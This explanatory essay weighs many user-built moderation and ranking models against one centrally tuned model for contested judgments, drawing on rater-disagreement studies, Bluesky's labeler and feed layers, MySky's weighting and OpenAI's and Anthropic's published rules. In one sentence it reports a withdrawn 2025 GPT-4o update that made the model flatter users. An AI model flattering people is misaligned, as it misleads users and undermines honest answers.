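# Many User-Built Models or One Central Model for Contested Judgments

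## What a contested judgment is and where models make it

Online services use artificial intelligence (AI) models to make far more decisions than any human staff could. Some of those decisions have no answer that everyone accepts, such as whether a post is hateful, which posts deserve attention, or how a chat assistant should speak about abortion. Some people who build and study these systems want such decisions made by many small models that users and communities build, choose and combine, while others want one model, with an institution that tunes it and is accountable for it.

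A contested judgment is a decision on which informed people disagree because their values or norms differ, not because some of them lack facts. Suppose a social network asks 100 people whether to hide a joke about how members of a religious minority dress. All of them understand the joke and have read the site's rules, but 55 say to leave it up and 45 say to hide it.

Asking more people does little to resolve the disagreement. With 100 answers, the share of all users who would leave the joke up could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%. With 10,000 answers split the same way, the range narrows to between 54% and 56%. The extra answers can establish which side is larger, but about 45% of users still disagree with it. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in a pilot study in which ten people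 rated each of 200 comments for toxicity, an umbrella term for insults, threats and similar abuse. For 78% of the comments, the share of raters calling the comment toxic was within 10% of its final value after five ratings, so the other five changed it little.

More context may not help either. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked people whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreements often persisted as they added raters and varied the context. Judging whether one sentence follows from another seems to leave less room for values than moderation does.

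### Telling disagreement from error

Some of the 45 may have misread the joke or clicked the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this kind of variation noise and separates it from the disagreement that arises when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much disagreement between raters is noise. Many rating projects ask the same person the same question twice as an attention check, and how often people contradict themselves indicates how many labels are slips. The paper corrects for these slips, then tests classifiers (models that assign an item, such as a post, a label or a score) against the opinions that each person seemed to hold steadily. On a standard toxicity task, classifiers' reported scores were .95, where 1 is perfect and .5 is guesswork.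 Against people's steady opinions, even a hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority label scored only .73. The same correction hardly changed the results for recognising objects in pictures.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses a public dataset in which three people labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their choice. Among pairs of raters who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% had highlighted sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These raters seem to have responded to the same content but disagreed about what counts as hateful. This evidence is limited, because the highlights of pairs who agreed on the label overlapped about as much, and three raters per post are too few to rule out carelessness in any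 one case.

Even experienced moderators disagree with each other. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reviews two audits in which volunteer moderators of large Reddit forums judged comments from their own forum. Moderators on the same team disagreed on 23% of cases in one audit and roughly one in seven in the other, although they were enforcing the same rules.

Contested judgments are different from factual errors and from decisions about plainly illegal content. A post that gives the wrong date for an election contains a factual error, which anyone can check. Images of child sexual abuse are plainly illegal, so the decision to remove them doesn't depend on raters' opinions. These distinctions are not always clear. Judges can differ on whether a speech amounts to criminal incitement, and *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional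 fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web links they assessed. Presumably some of their disagreement came from thin evidence and some from different ideas of what counts as misleading, and only the second kind is a contested judgment.

### How training turns a split into one answer

To build a moderation classifier, a company usually writes guidelines and pays annotators to label thousands of posts. It combines the labels on each post into one, then trains a model to match the combined labels as closely as possible. The model is then used to classify posts that no annotator has seen.

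The split disappears when the company combines the labels. Hugging Face's *Civil Comments* page documents a public collection of about two million comments from news sites, each listed with the fraction of annotators who called it toxic. Typically 3 to 10 people rated each comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. A well-known competition on this data turned that fraction into a yes-or-no target with a cut-off of 0.5, according to Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* page. Under that rule, the joke's score of 0.45 becomes 0, the same label as a comment that no annotator called toxic.

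With so few raters, the label may not reflect the majority view. If 45% of users would hide the joke and a company asks three of them at random, there is a 43% chance that at least two say "hide it". With five raters, the chance of a majority saying so is still 41%. In close cases, the label that engineers treat as the correct answer therefore matches the majority view only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

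An engineer can keep the split by training on the proportions. If a share *p* of raters said "hide it" and the model outputs *q*, the usual training penalty is −[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)], which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A model that learns from all 100 answers should therefore output 0.45 for the joke. But the service still has to show the joke or hide it, so somebody picks a cut-off. The joke stays up if the cut-off is 0.5 and is hidden if it is 0.4. Either way, at least 45 people in every 100 disagree with the single decision made for everyone.

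Muhumuza and colleagues compared the two kinds of training. On posts where raters had split between "hateful" and "offensive", the model trained on proportions was not significantly more accurate than the one trained on majority votes. Its average confidence when it was wrong was somewhat lower, at 0.65 against 0.71. On many of these posts, a "wrong" answer is one that matches the label chosen by one rater rather than the label chosen by the other two.

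### Classifying from a written instruction

Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was built with this older method. Its last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which attributes the closure to advances in AI and reduced demand for such a standalone tool.

The newer method uses a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary prose. The service joins its written policy and the post into a single text, and the model returns a label (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, *Policy-as-Prompt*, 2025). *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that content *C* violates policy *P*. The service can change the policy by editing a sentence, whereas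 with the older method it would have to collect new labels and train the model again.

OpenAI has released models for this purpose that anyone can download. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that writes its own rule about posts on cheating. OpenAI points out that an older classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from examples. The company also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

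Written instructions are also fragile. Palla and colleagues note that replacing paragraphs with bullet points can change a model's output. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) also points to the tricks people use to get around such systems, and concludes that moderating by written instructions is not stable enough to rely on alone. Some researchers have brought back labelled examples. One set-up in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave the model ten labelled posts for each category of unsafe content.

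Whether to hide the joke is still an open question. If the policy is "hide hateful posts", the 55 and the 45 disagree about what "hateful" means, and the model has to choose a reading. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks a single meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. They acknowledge that institutions do this too, but usually through procedures with identifiable authors whose decisions others can contest. A tighter rule, such as "hide jokes that mock religious dress", would leave the model less to interpret, and the 55 would then disagree with whoever wrote the rule.

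### Moderation, ranking and assistants

Models make contested judgments in three main settings. One is content moderation, where a service decides whether to remove a post, hide it behind a click or attach a warning. Removal affects every reader, but a warning can be shown to only some of them. YouTube also uses classifiers to decide which videos can earn advertising money.

Ranking is less visible. A feed has room near the top for only a few posts, so a model scores the candidates and sorts them. The joke may break no rule and still rank four-hundredth, where hardly anyone will see it. Its author gets no notice and has nothing to appeal. Even choosing what to score, such as likely clicks or replies, involves a view about what deserves attention.

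An assistant writes the content itself, so it must judge whether to answer, what to include and what tone to take. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave. OpenAI's later commentary, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), discusses a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the rulebook, the assistant should simply help, and opening with ethical questions is a violation. Many thoughtful people would want the assistant to raise those questions first. OpenAI does not expect smarter models to resolve such cases, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade off values.

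### The range between many models and one

Composable models are separate classifiers or rankers that users or communities build and that others can adopt, weight and combine. A unified model is one model that a central body tunes and whose judgments apply to everyone on a service. These are the ends of a range. Between them, a service can run one classifier and let each user set the cut-off, so that the same joke is hidden from one person and shown to another. It can also run a steerable model, which judges by whatever values or policy a user or community states. Jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022) predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the operator choose whose votes count. On Reddit, volunteers govern each forum under the company's site-wide rules.

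Wherever a service sits on this range, it needs a default, which is the judgment users get if they choose nothing. It will usually also have a floor of rules that no user can switch off. OpenAI uses both: its assistant has a hard rule against helping anyone make a bomb, and a default against abuse that users can generally override, for example by asking to be insulted for fun. Defaults matter even on a fully composable service, because newcomers see a feed before they pick one. Whoever selects that feed makes a contested judgment for everyone who never changes it.

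Arguments about this range often treat three questions as one: who writes the standard, who runs the model, and whom the result binds. The answers can differ. A news site that used Perspective relied on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and its computers, but the result bound the site's own commenters. The gaming forum writes its own rule and can run OpenAI's model on its own machines, although OpenAI's training still shapes how the model applies the rule. A person who writes a private filter for a large platform may rely on the platform to run it, but the filter changes only that person's feed. "User control" could describe either of the last two cases, and the differences between them matter when something goes wrong.

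### Where the two camps part

Both camps can accept that people split 55 to 45, but they disagree about whether a service should give everyone the same answer. Advocates of composable models see the joke as an easy case, because the 45 percent who object can hide it without removing it for everyone else. Advocates of a unified model can reply that hiding the joke protects only the person who hides it, since the people it mocks still live among those who read it. Much therefore depends on whether a harm falls on the viewer, who can opt out, or on someone else, who cannot. The more harms fall on third parties, the higher the minimum standard for everyone has to be, and the less users can choose for themselves.

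They also disagree about power. A central body that tunes one model gives people somewhere to complain, but it also has a great deal of influence over what millions of them see. Spreading the judgments among many builders reduces that influence, but it can leave a person whose post has disappeared from thousands of feeds with nobody to complain to.

Other disputes are about facts. If few people change a setting, whoever sets the default in practice governs a composable service. Small models may make more mistakes than one large model, or may fit their communities better. Organised groups might find it easier to take control of a volunteer's filter than a company's, or might gain more from controlling the company's. People who filter by their own standards may have less in common to argue about, but a single standard that nearly half of them reject could also drive them apart.

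## The case for many models that users build and combine

Supporters of user-built models argue that when informed people split 55 to 45 over a joke, the company that hosts it has no special right to decide which side prevails. They want outside groups to write filters and rankings, and each user to choose among them.

Mike Masnick, a technology writer, made this case in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A protocol is a set of technical rules that lets different companies' programs exchange messages. Email runs on protocols, so a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user. Masnick wanted social networks to work the same way, with one shared pool of posts and many competing ways to read it. A civil liberties group might publish one filter and a political party another, and a user could adopt either and adjust it. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's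 chief executive, cited the essay when he announced a team called Bluesky to explore rebuilding Twitter on such a protocol, as Masnick (2019) recounted in *Reason* magazine. Bluesky is now a separate social network, and Masnick sits on its board, according to Masnick and Beadon's posts on protocols at Techdirt.

A working group at the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet reached a similar idea while studying the power of the largest platforms. The group first met in 2020 under the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Its *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* proposed middleware, which is third-party software between a platform and its users that filters or ranks content for them. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), Keller gives the examples of a user watching YouTube through a racial-justice lens from a group affiliated with Black Lives Matter, or browsing a G-rated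 Facebook from Disney.

Middleware can run on top of existing platforms only if their owners allow it. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) describes Block Together, a tool that let Twitter users share lists of accounts to block. It stopped working after Twitter ended the export of these lists. No single company can close off access to an open protocol, which is a large part of Masnick's case for open protocols.

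### The argument for letting users choose

Masnick starts from contested judgments, such as whether a forceful opinion is harassment when its recipient experiences it that way. A platform that handles hundreds of millions of posts a day still has to rule on such cases, and every ruling angers somebody. Hogg and colleagues add that cultures and communities differ widely over nudity, gore and insults, so a company will struggle to write one rule that suits them all.

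A company could respond to disagreement by following the majority or looking for a compromise that most people can live with, so disagreement alone does not show that users should choose. Fukuyama objects to the company having that power at all. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, he says large corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what to amplify or suppress. Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology* summarises an argument in which he and two colleagues compare the platforms' power to a loaded gun on a table. The people there now may never fire it, but someone with worse intentions could sit down later.

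In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), Fukuyama finds four other remedies inadequate: breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users move their data, and tightening privacy law. Middleware would leave the platforms large but take away much of their editorial control, because many outside providers would decide what to fact-check or filter. Bluesky similarly argues that its design protects users if a company changes its policies under political pressure.

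Several critics replied that middleware would not stop toxic content and might spread more of it. Fukuyama, in *The Future of Platform Power*, answered that they had overlooked how illegitimate it is to use public or private power to suppress such speech. His position is hard to refute with data because, if he is right about legitimacy, evidence that middleware leaves more abuse in circulation would show a drawback of the policy but would not give companies the right to decide what to suppress. A reader who thinks a company may set rules for its own service has no reason to accept this argument, and will want to know how much more abuse would circulate.

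Supporters also argue that communities know things about themselves that a central team does not. Blacksky, a project for Black users, runs feeds and moderation on Bluesky's network. *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (Lauwerends, 2026) describes digital blackface as one harm that Blacksky recognises. The term covers non-Black people using pictures or GIFs of Black people to express their own emotions. A general hate-speech classifier could easily miss this because the image may contain no slur and the caption may be friendly. In *Reflections from the Trust and Safety Research Conference at Stanford!*, Coghill (2026) says her research on digital misogynoir, or online hostility towards Black women, helped shape Blacksky's moderation.

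These accounts come from people involved with the project. They are good evidence that a community can name a harm that a general rulebook leaves out, but they do not measure how accurately its moderators spot it. Black users may also disagree about a particular GIF, so the problem of contested judgments can arise within the community too.

Another argument is that services have more reason to treat users well when unhappy users can easily leave. Masnick points out that someone who dislikes Gmail can move to another provider and still write to all the same people, which gives Google a reason to treat its users well. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with the people there. In *Composable Moderation*, Graber (2023), then Bluesky's chief executive, compares a centralised platform to a country that sends every dispute to its Supreme Court. She likens networks of separately run servers to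 a country of states, where people can move if they dislike the local rules, though moving is usually difficult and expensive. Bluesky separates moderation from the servers that hold accounts, so a user can change moderators without changing servers.

This right to leave belongs mainly to readers, who can stop using a filter they dislike. A writer can't make other people stop using a filter that hides the writer's posts.

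The last argument is that nobody knows in advance which filters will work. Masnick imagines a million moderation systems handling the same posts differently, with users moving to the ones they prefer. Some such experiments already run without a platform's help. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed of posts about academic papers, built by researchers and used by more than 1,000 people a day. People who adopted it interacted more with posts about research. *Model Plurality* extends the argument to AI models in general. It warns that similar models could narrow the concepts people think with, and recommends building in variety through data, architecture, training methods and the wider market so that new values can emerge.

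Popularity is a weak test of quality, though, since the most popular filter might simply be the one that flatters its users. Many experiments also fail for practical reasons. Hogg and colleagues report that volunteer moderation teams on Bluesky struggled with the volume of requests, and that internal disagreements broke up some teams.

Masnick worried that such a system would be too complicated, because most people don't want to adjust dozens of settings. He expected them to rely on organisations they trust. Newer tools are meant to reduce this effort. Bluesky's Attie assistant builds a feed from a description in ordinary language, such as a request for electronic music from people the user knows, according to Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product*. Alexandria, a Stanford project, lets people re-rank a feed by values they pick from a library. Whether such tools should exist doesn't depend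 on how many people use them.

### One post's path through Bluesky

Suppose someone posts the joke about religious dress on Bluesky. The post goes to the author's host, a server that stores accounts and their posts. A relay gathers new posts from many hosts into one stream. Another service, called an AppView, indexes the stream and answers requests from the apps on people's phones.

Anyone using Bluesky's app is subject to the company's own moderation first. In the plan that Graber describes, automated filters remove illegal content and label objectionable material, and the company's administrators then apply its rules. They can take the joke down if they decide it breaks those rules. If they leave it up and it is a reply to another post, it may still become less visible. Bluesky's *Progress Update* explains that the company uses a model to identify toxic or bad-faith replies and moves them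 down in threads, search results and notifications.

Labelers are services that attach labels to posts or accounts. An interfaith group could run one and mark the joke "religious mockery", using volunteers, a classifier or both. According to Bluesky's account of its moderation architecture, the group has to specify for each label whether it is information or an alert, whether the app should blur the whole post, only its images or nothing, and whether the default setting is hide, warn or ignore. Labels can also be mild, such as "Satire" or "Politics".

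The AppView sends the joke unchanged, together with its label, and the app then follows each subscriber's setting. Subscribers who chose "hide" do not see the joke, those who chose "warn" see a notice they can click through, and those who chose "ignore" see the joke as usual, as does anyone who never subscribed. Subscribers who see another such joke can report it to whichever of their labelers they choose, although labelers don't have to accept reports.

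Third-party labels supplement Bluesky's own moderation. Adding labelers can therefore hide more posts from a reader, but it cannot restore a post that the company has removed.

The joke still needs a feed to reach users. A custom feed is a ranking built by someone other than the platform, who decides which posts to include and in what order. A gardening feed would probably leave the joke out. The popular For You feed finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently, as Spacecowboy explains in *Serving the For You feed*. It would show the joke to people whose tastes resemble those of the joke's fans, without assessing whether the joke is offensive. Suder (2024) explains in *A complete guide to Bluesky* that users can also remove Bluesky's own Discover feed and make the chronological Following feed their main one.

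*AT Moderation Architecture*, by Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold (bnewbold.net), describes what each moderation layer can do. Readers can replace some layers much more easily than others.

| Layer | What its operator can do | Can the reader replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Suspend the author's account or delete a media file, but not remove a single post | No. The author can move to another host |
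| Relay | Stop passing on the author's posts, or refuse a whole host | Not directly |
| AppView | Block the joke in every app that relies on that AppView | Only if the app offers a choice, or by changing apps |
| App | Make certain labelers compulsory, including its own | Yes, by changing apps |
| Third-party labeler | Label the joke or its author | Yes, in the settings |
| Custom feed | Include, rank or omit the joke | Yes, in the settings |

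Changing apps may not let a user see the joke. An app with different moderation can show it if Bluesky has only hidden it through a label. But if Bluesky has blocked the joke in its AppView, it will also be missing from every other app that gets its posts from that AppView. The reader then needs an app that uses a different AppView, and running an AppView takes far more work than publishing a filter.

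Newbold describes this as deliberate. He says operators should act at deeper layers against more harmful content, which makes their decisions harder to get around. A disturbing picture might get a warning that readers can switch off, while images of extreme abuse should disappear from all of Bluesky's infrastructure. Users can therefore replace many moderation judgments, but those made at the infrastructure level are harder to avoid. Newbold also says apps should support moderation services, because he expects these to be the hardest part of the network to keep running independently.

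### MySky, a feed with visible settings

MySky is a custom feed on Bluesky that lets users adjust the ranking. A research project at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University runs the feed and renamed it MySky in August 2026 (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*). The team wants other builders to copy it. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) argues that at least one widely used algorithm should be open for anyone to use and study.

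The feed begins with candidate generators, programs that each pick a few hundred possibly relevant posts from the whole network. They draw on people the user follows, posts those people liked, authors and topics the user has liked before, and posts that are popular generally. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a settings panel that gives these sources shares of 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Raising one share lowers the others. Users can also shorten the panel's time window to a few hours or extend it to a week.

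Signal generators then score each candidate. One estimates the probability that this user will engage with the post by liking, sharing or answering it. According to AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026), it is a "two-tower" model. One half turns information about the user into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for the post. The more closely the lists match, the higher the estimate.

The other signal is constructiveness. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) lists reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect among the qualities that raise a post's score. Generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. Angry posts can still do well, because the score is meant to reward conflict that helps people relate across a difference. The score builds on classifiers from Jigsaw's Perspective, so the team will need a replacement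 if MySky still depends on that service when it closes.

MySky combines the signals into one number for each post. Engagement and constructiveness each start with a weight of 0.50, and users can change either weight with a slider. A separate slider controls politics. A re-ranking step then applies penalties for repeated authors and topics, so that one busy account or one news story doesn't fill the feed. A panel headed "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how each of these parts affected its position.

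The sliders let users change how much constructiveness counts, but not how it is defined. Someone who thinks moral outrage is a proper response to injustice can give the score less weight, but cannot stop MySky from counting outrage against a post. The team is working on a large language model that will score posts against a user's own written description. AT Protocol still listed the model as "coming soon" in September 2026.

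By then MySky had more than 60,000 daily users. Its code is open, so other builders can run the whole system, but doing so means processing every post on the network as it appears, which costs thousands of dollars a month. The team therefore recommends that most developers use MySky's computers through a programming interface. This makes building a feed cheaper, but many feeds then depend on one provider. Simpler designs can cost much less. Willison (2026) notes that about 72,000 people use the For You feed, which its builder runs from a gaming PC in a living room.

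### How weights turn ratings into an order

The arithmetic behind such sliders is a weighted sum. With three classifiers, a post's score is

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃

where each *r* is one classifier's rating of the post and each *w* is the weight the user gives that classifier.

Suppose a city plans to ban cars from its centre, and three people post about it. One explains the traffic data, one describes how the ban would affect her shop, and one shares a cartoon mocking the mayor. Three classifiers rate each post from 0 to 1 for how informative, civil and funny it is. Ana weights these ratings 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ben mostly wants to laugh, so he weights them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

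| Post | Informative | Civil | Funny | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic data | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Shopkeeper's story | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Cartoon | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Ana's score for the traffic post, for example, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.79. She sees that post first and the cartoon last, and Ben sees them in the opposite order. They agree on every rating and differ only in what they want from a feed, so neither order is a mistake.

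In a weighted sum, a high rating on one quality can make up for a low rating on another. Ben's cartoon comes first despite its poor rating for civility. If he never wanted to see uncivil posts, he would need a labeler set to "hide", because a weight only moves posts up or down.

The sum also works only if the ratings share a scale. Suppose the humour classifier comes from a different builder and rates posts from 0 to 100. The three posts now get 10, 50 and 90 for humour, and Ana's scores become 1.78, 5.48 and 9.21. The cartoon moves from last to first, although she gave humour only a tenth of the weight.

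That error would be easy to spot, but a subtler version can arise even when every rating lies between 0 and 1. Engagement is a probability, and it is usually low because most people like or answer only a small fraction of the posts they see. In one pool of posts, predicted engagement might run from 0.01 to 0.05 and constructiveness from 0.2 to 0.8. With equal weights of 0.5, engagement could change a post's score by at most 0.02 and constructiveness by as much as 0.30. Constructiveness would then have fifteen times the influence of engagement, even though both sliders were set to the same number.

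A builder can correct for this by rescaling the ratings. A common method is to subtract the average rating from each post's rating and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. The builder still has to choose which posts to calculate the average and standard deviation from. If the builder uses one day's candidate posts and nearly all of them are civil, rescaling will turn small differences in civility into large ones.

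Overlap between classifiers is harder to fix. Suppose Cara cares equally about civility and humour, so she weights each at 0.5. The cartoon scores 0.60 and the traffic post 0.45, so the cartoon comes first. She then adds a classifier for respect, which happens to give every post the same rating as the civility classifier, and weights all three equally. The traffic post now comes first, with 0.57 to the cartoon's 0.50, because the sum counts nearly the same quality twice. MySky's list of constructive qualities includes some that may well overlap, such as compassion and respect.

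Builders can look for double counting by measuring how closely two classifiers' ratings correlate, and can then put similar classifiers under a single weight. But ratings can also correlate when the classifiers measure different qualities. Informative posts may often be civil too, and a user might reasonably want to reward both. Ana, Ben and Cara are unlikely to run these checks themselves. A team that designs all the scores can run them before users see the sliders. If the classifiers come from builders working independently, whoever assembles the feed has to decide how to put them on a common scale and which ones measure the same thing, and those decisions affect the order of posts before any user moves a slider.

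## The case for one centrally tuned model

A single team can make the scores in a feed work together before anyone uses them. Supporters of central tuning want an institution to handle contested judgments the same way, by writing one standard, training a model to apply it, and repairing the model when it fails.

Some of these supporters have worked on trust and safety teams, which write and enforce a platform's rules. Yoel Roth led Twitter's team and now writes with Samantha Lai, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, about what smaller services lack. Others are scholars who responded to Fukuyama's middleware proposal in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2021. The laboratories that publish one standard of conduct for their assistants are also supporters, at least in part.

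Few critics of middleware want one company to settle everything. In a 2021 exchange that Reisman (2021) summarises in *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*, Robert Faris and Joan Donovan of Harvard called middleware "fragmentation by design" and were reluctant to cut back the existing system before someone had found a better one. Nathalie Maréchal, of the watchdog group Ranking Digital Rights, feared that middleware would break up trust and safety teams. But she also thought targeted advertising was incompatible with democracy, so she was not defending the platforms as they stood.

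### How a company tunes one model

Suppose a platform decides to hide jokes that mock religious dress. Its staff write the rule, with examples of posts that break it and posts that don't, and train or instruct a classifier to apply it. They then run it on labelled posts kept out of training, and count the jokes it missed and the harmless posts it hid. If the results are poor, they change the cut-off or the wording and test again. After release, they sample live decisions, read complaints and look for new tricks, such as deliberate misspellings. They turn what they find into new labelled examples and repeat the process.

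Models need continual maintenance after release. Roth and Lai (2024), in *Securing Federated Platforms*, point out that models drift, meaning they begin to catch too much or too little as behaviour on the platform changes. A rule of thumb that catches spammers one day may miss them or flag other users the next.

Laboratories use a similar cycle for assistants. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its assistant, Claude, which sets out the values and priorities it wants the model to have. During training, the model criticises and revises its own answers against these principles, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also uses the document to produce training examples and rank alternative responses, as Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

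At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. The company measures the gap by testing its models on scenarios that cover as many of the document's rules as possible. It says a gap remains because training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and because no training covers every situation. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

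A correction to a central model can reach every user at once, but so can a bad change, such as the 2025 GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it made the model flatter people.

### What the written rules leave to users

Central rules rarely cover everything. Hogg and colleagues describe how Reddit's volunteer moderators, working within site-wide rules, can remove posts, ban users and add their own rules, such as no pictures of dogs in a forum for cats. Ordinary users mostly just choose which forums to join.

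The Model Spec leaves more to the individual. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, and when two conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, even through OpenAI's own system messages | Never help to create biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
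| Developer | The company building an app on the model | A shop's chatbot discusses only the shop's products |
| User | Users or developers, by asking explicitly | Answer objectively |
| Guideline | Users or developers, even by implication | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

Because objectivity is a user-level default, someone who asks about abortion should get an even-handed answer unless they request something else, such as the strongest case against it. OpenAI wants such requests to be explicit so that the assistant doesn't drift towards one side based on hints about the user's politics. For ChatGPT, the company also promises that personalisation and localisation will not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. The default standard of objectivity, which is above that level, should therefore not vary by location.

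Users can ask for a different point of view, but they can't change what counts as objective by default, so anyone who asks a plain question gets OpenAI's idea of balance. Still, the Model Spec only partly supports the case for a unified model, because most of its contested judgments are defaults that a user can change in a sentence. Anthropic's constitution also combines fixed limits with deference to users. It includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons, but according to The Decoder, it tells Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

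### Treating like cases alike

Suppose two comedians post nearly the same joke about religious dress. On a composable service, one joke may be hidden from thousands of users because a volunteer at a popular labeler happened to see it, while the other stays visible. A central rule, applied consistently, would hide both or neither. Consistency matters most to people who write posts, since they cannot choose their readers' filters. A public rule also helps outsiders tell whether a strange decision was intended or a mistake, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for publishing the Model Spec.

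A consistent model can also make the same mistake for everyone. If it mistakes a religious group's jokes about itself for hostility, it will hide them in every feed, and readers will have no other filter to try. Roth and Lai want small services to have more automated tools, but they acknowledge that automated moderation has sometimes removed marginalised communities' posts disproportionately or without justification.

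People also disagree about which cases are alike. A joke about a religion may be affectionate when a believer tells it and hostile when an outsider does, so a rule based only on the words may treat different cases as the same. Some unequal treatment is harmless. A cat forum wrongs nobody by removing a dog photo that another forum would welcome, because the person who posted it chose the forum and could have read its rules. The argument for equal treatment is stronger when a service suspends an account, removes a post from the whole network or cuts off advertising income, since an author can't avoid those decisions by picking another forum.

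### Knowing who decided

When one institution writes the standard, people who object know whom to address. Hogg and colleagues admit that with middleware, it is unclear what authority, if any, would check providers for poor security or discriminatory policies. A published standard also gives critics a text they can cite when they challenge its author. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, considers Anthropic's document a meaningful gain in transparency. He notes that it even discloses that the company's interests generally take precedence over those of users. Users may still have no way to change that priority, however.

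In a debate transcribed in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021), Maréchal suggested that moderation might be a natural monopoly, a service that one large provider can supply more cheaply than several competitors. She made her support conditional on "tremendous amounts of oversight and accountability." A right of appeal could provide some of that, but it would have to be created separately, because publishing a rule does not give anyone a way to appeal.

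Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who once worked for Google, argued in the same debate that a large decision-maker is easy to find and therefore easy to pressure. She gave the example of China getting Apple to remove the *New York Times* app from its Chinese store. The owner of a central model can also change it for everyone, a worry that xAI's chatbot Grok has made familiar. Keller said she understood why trust and safety staff could not imagine wanting to fragment their work against hate speech and disinformation. She still sided with Fukuyama, because she did not want unaccountable companies to enforce speech restrictions that the US Constitution bars the government from imposing.

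### Paying for the work once

Keller supports middleware, but she gave an example of how it can duplicate work. Suppose a video of a man on a horse, singing in Kurdish, spreads widely. Every provider that wants to judge it needs a translation. If the video shows a flag that means a great deal to Kurds and Turks, every provider also needs someone who recognises it. With 50 independent providers, 50 people may end up researching the same flag.

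Emergency cover is another cost that is almost as high for a small service as for a large one. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Covering 20 languages takes 84 people. That is one employee for every 1.2 million users on a platform with 100 million users, but one for every 119 on a service with 10,000. Meta can afford such cover. It had more than 15,000 moderators on staff in 2024, according to *Online Safety and the “Great Decentralization”* (Lai and Roth, 2024).

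Maréchal thought these costs counted more against competing moderators than against competing feeds, because ranking relies mostly on algorithms, while moderation needs people who know many languages and subjects. Keller doubted that ranking and moderation were so separate, since a platform can respond to a bad post by ranking it lower.

Security is also easier to provide centrally. Roth and Lai compared the documented tools of 12 services in early 2024. Facebook, Reddit and YouTube could all block harmful links and automatically match uploads against known abusive images. Mastodon, a network of separately run servers, could do neither, and Bluesky could do only the second. Mastodon and Bluesky may have caught up since, but some threats are hard to see from a single server even with good tools. In 2016 a Russian operation ran a Twitter account in the name of "Crystal Johnson", supposedly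 an African-American woman. Most of its posts were true, so a classifier checking them one at a time for falsehoods would have found little to remove. Investigators have to look for patterns across accounts, which is hard when 500 fake accounts are spread over 100 servers and each administrator sees about five.

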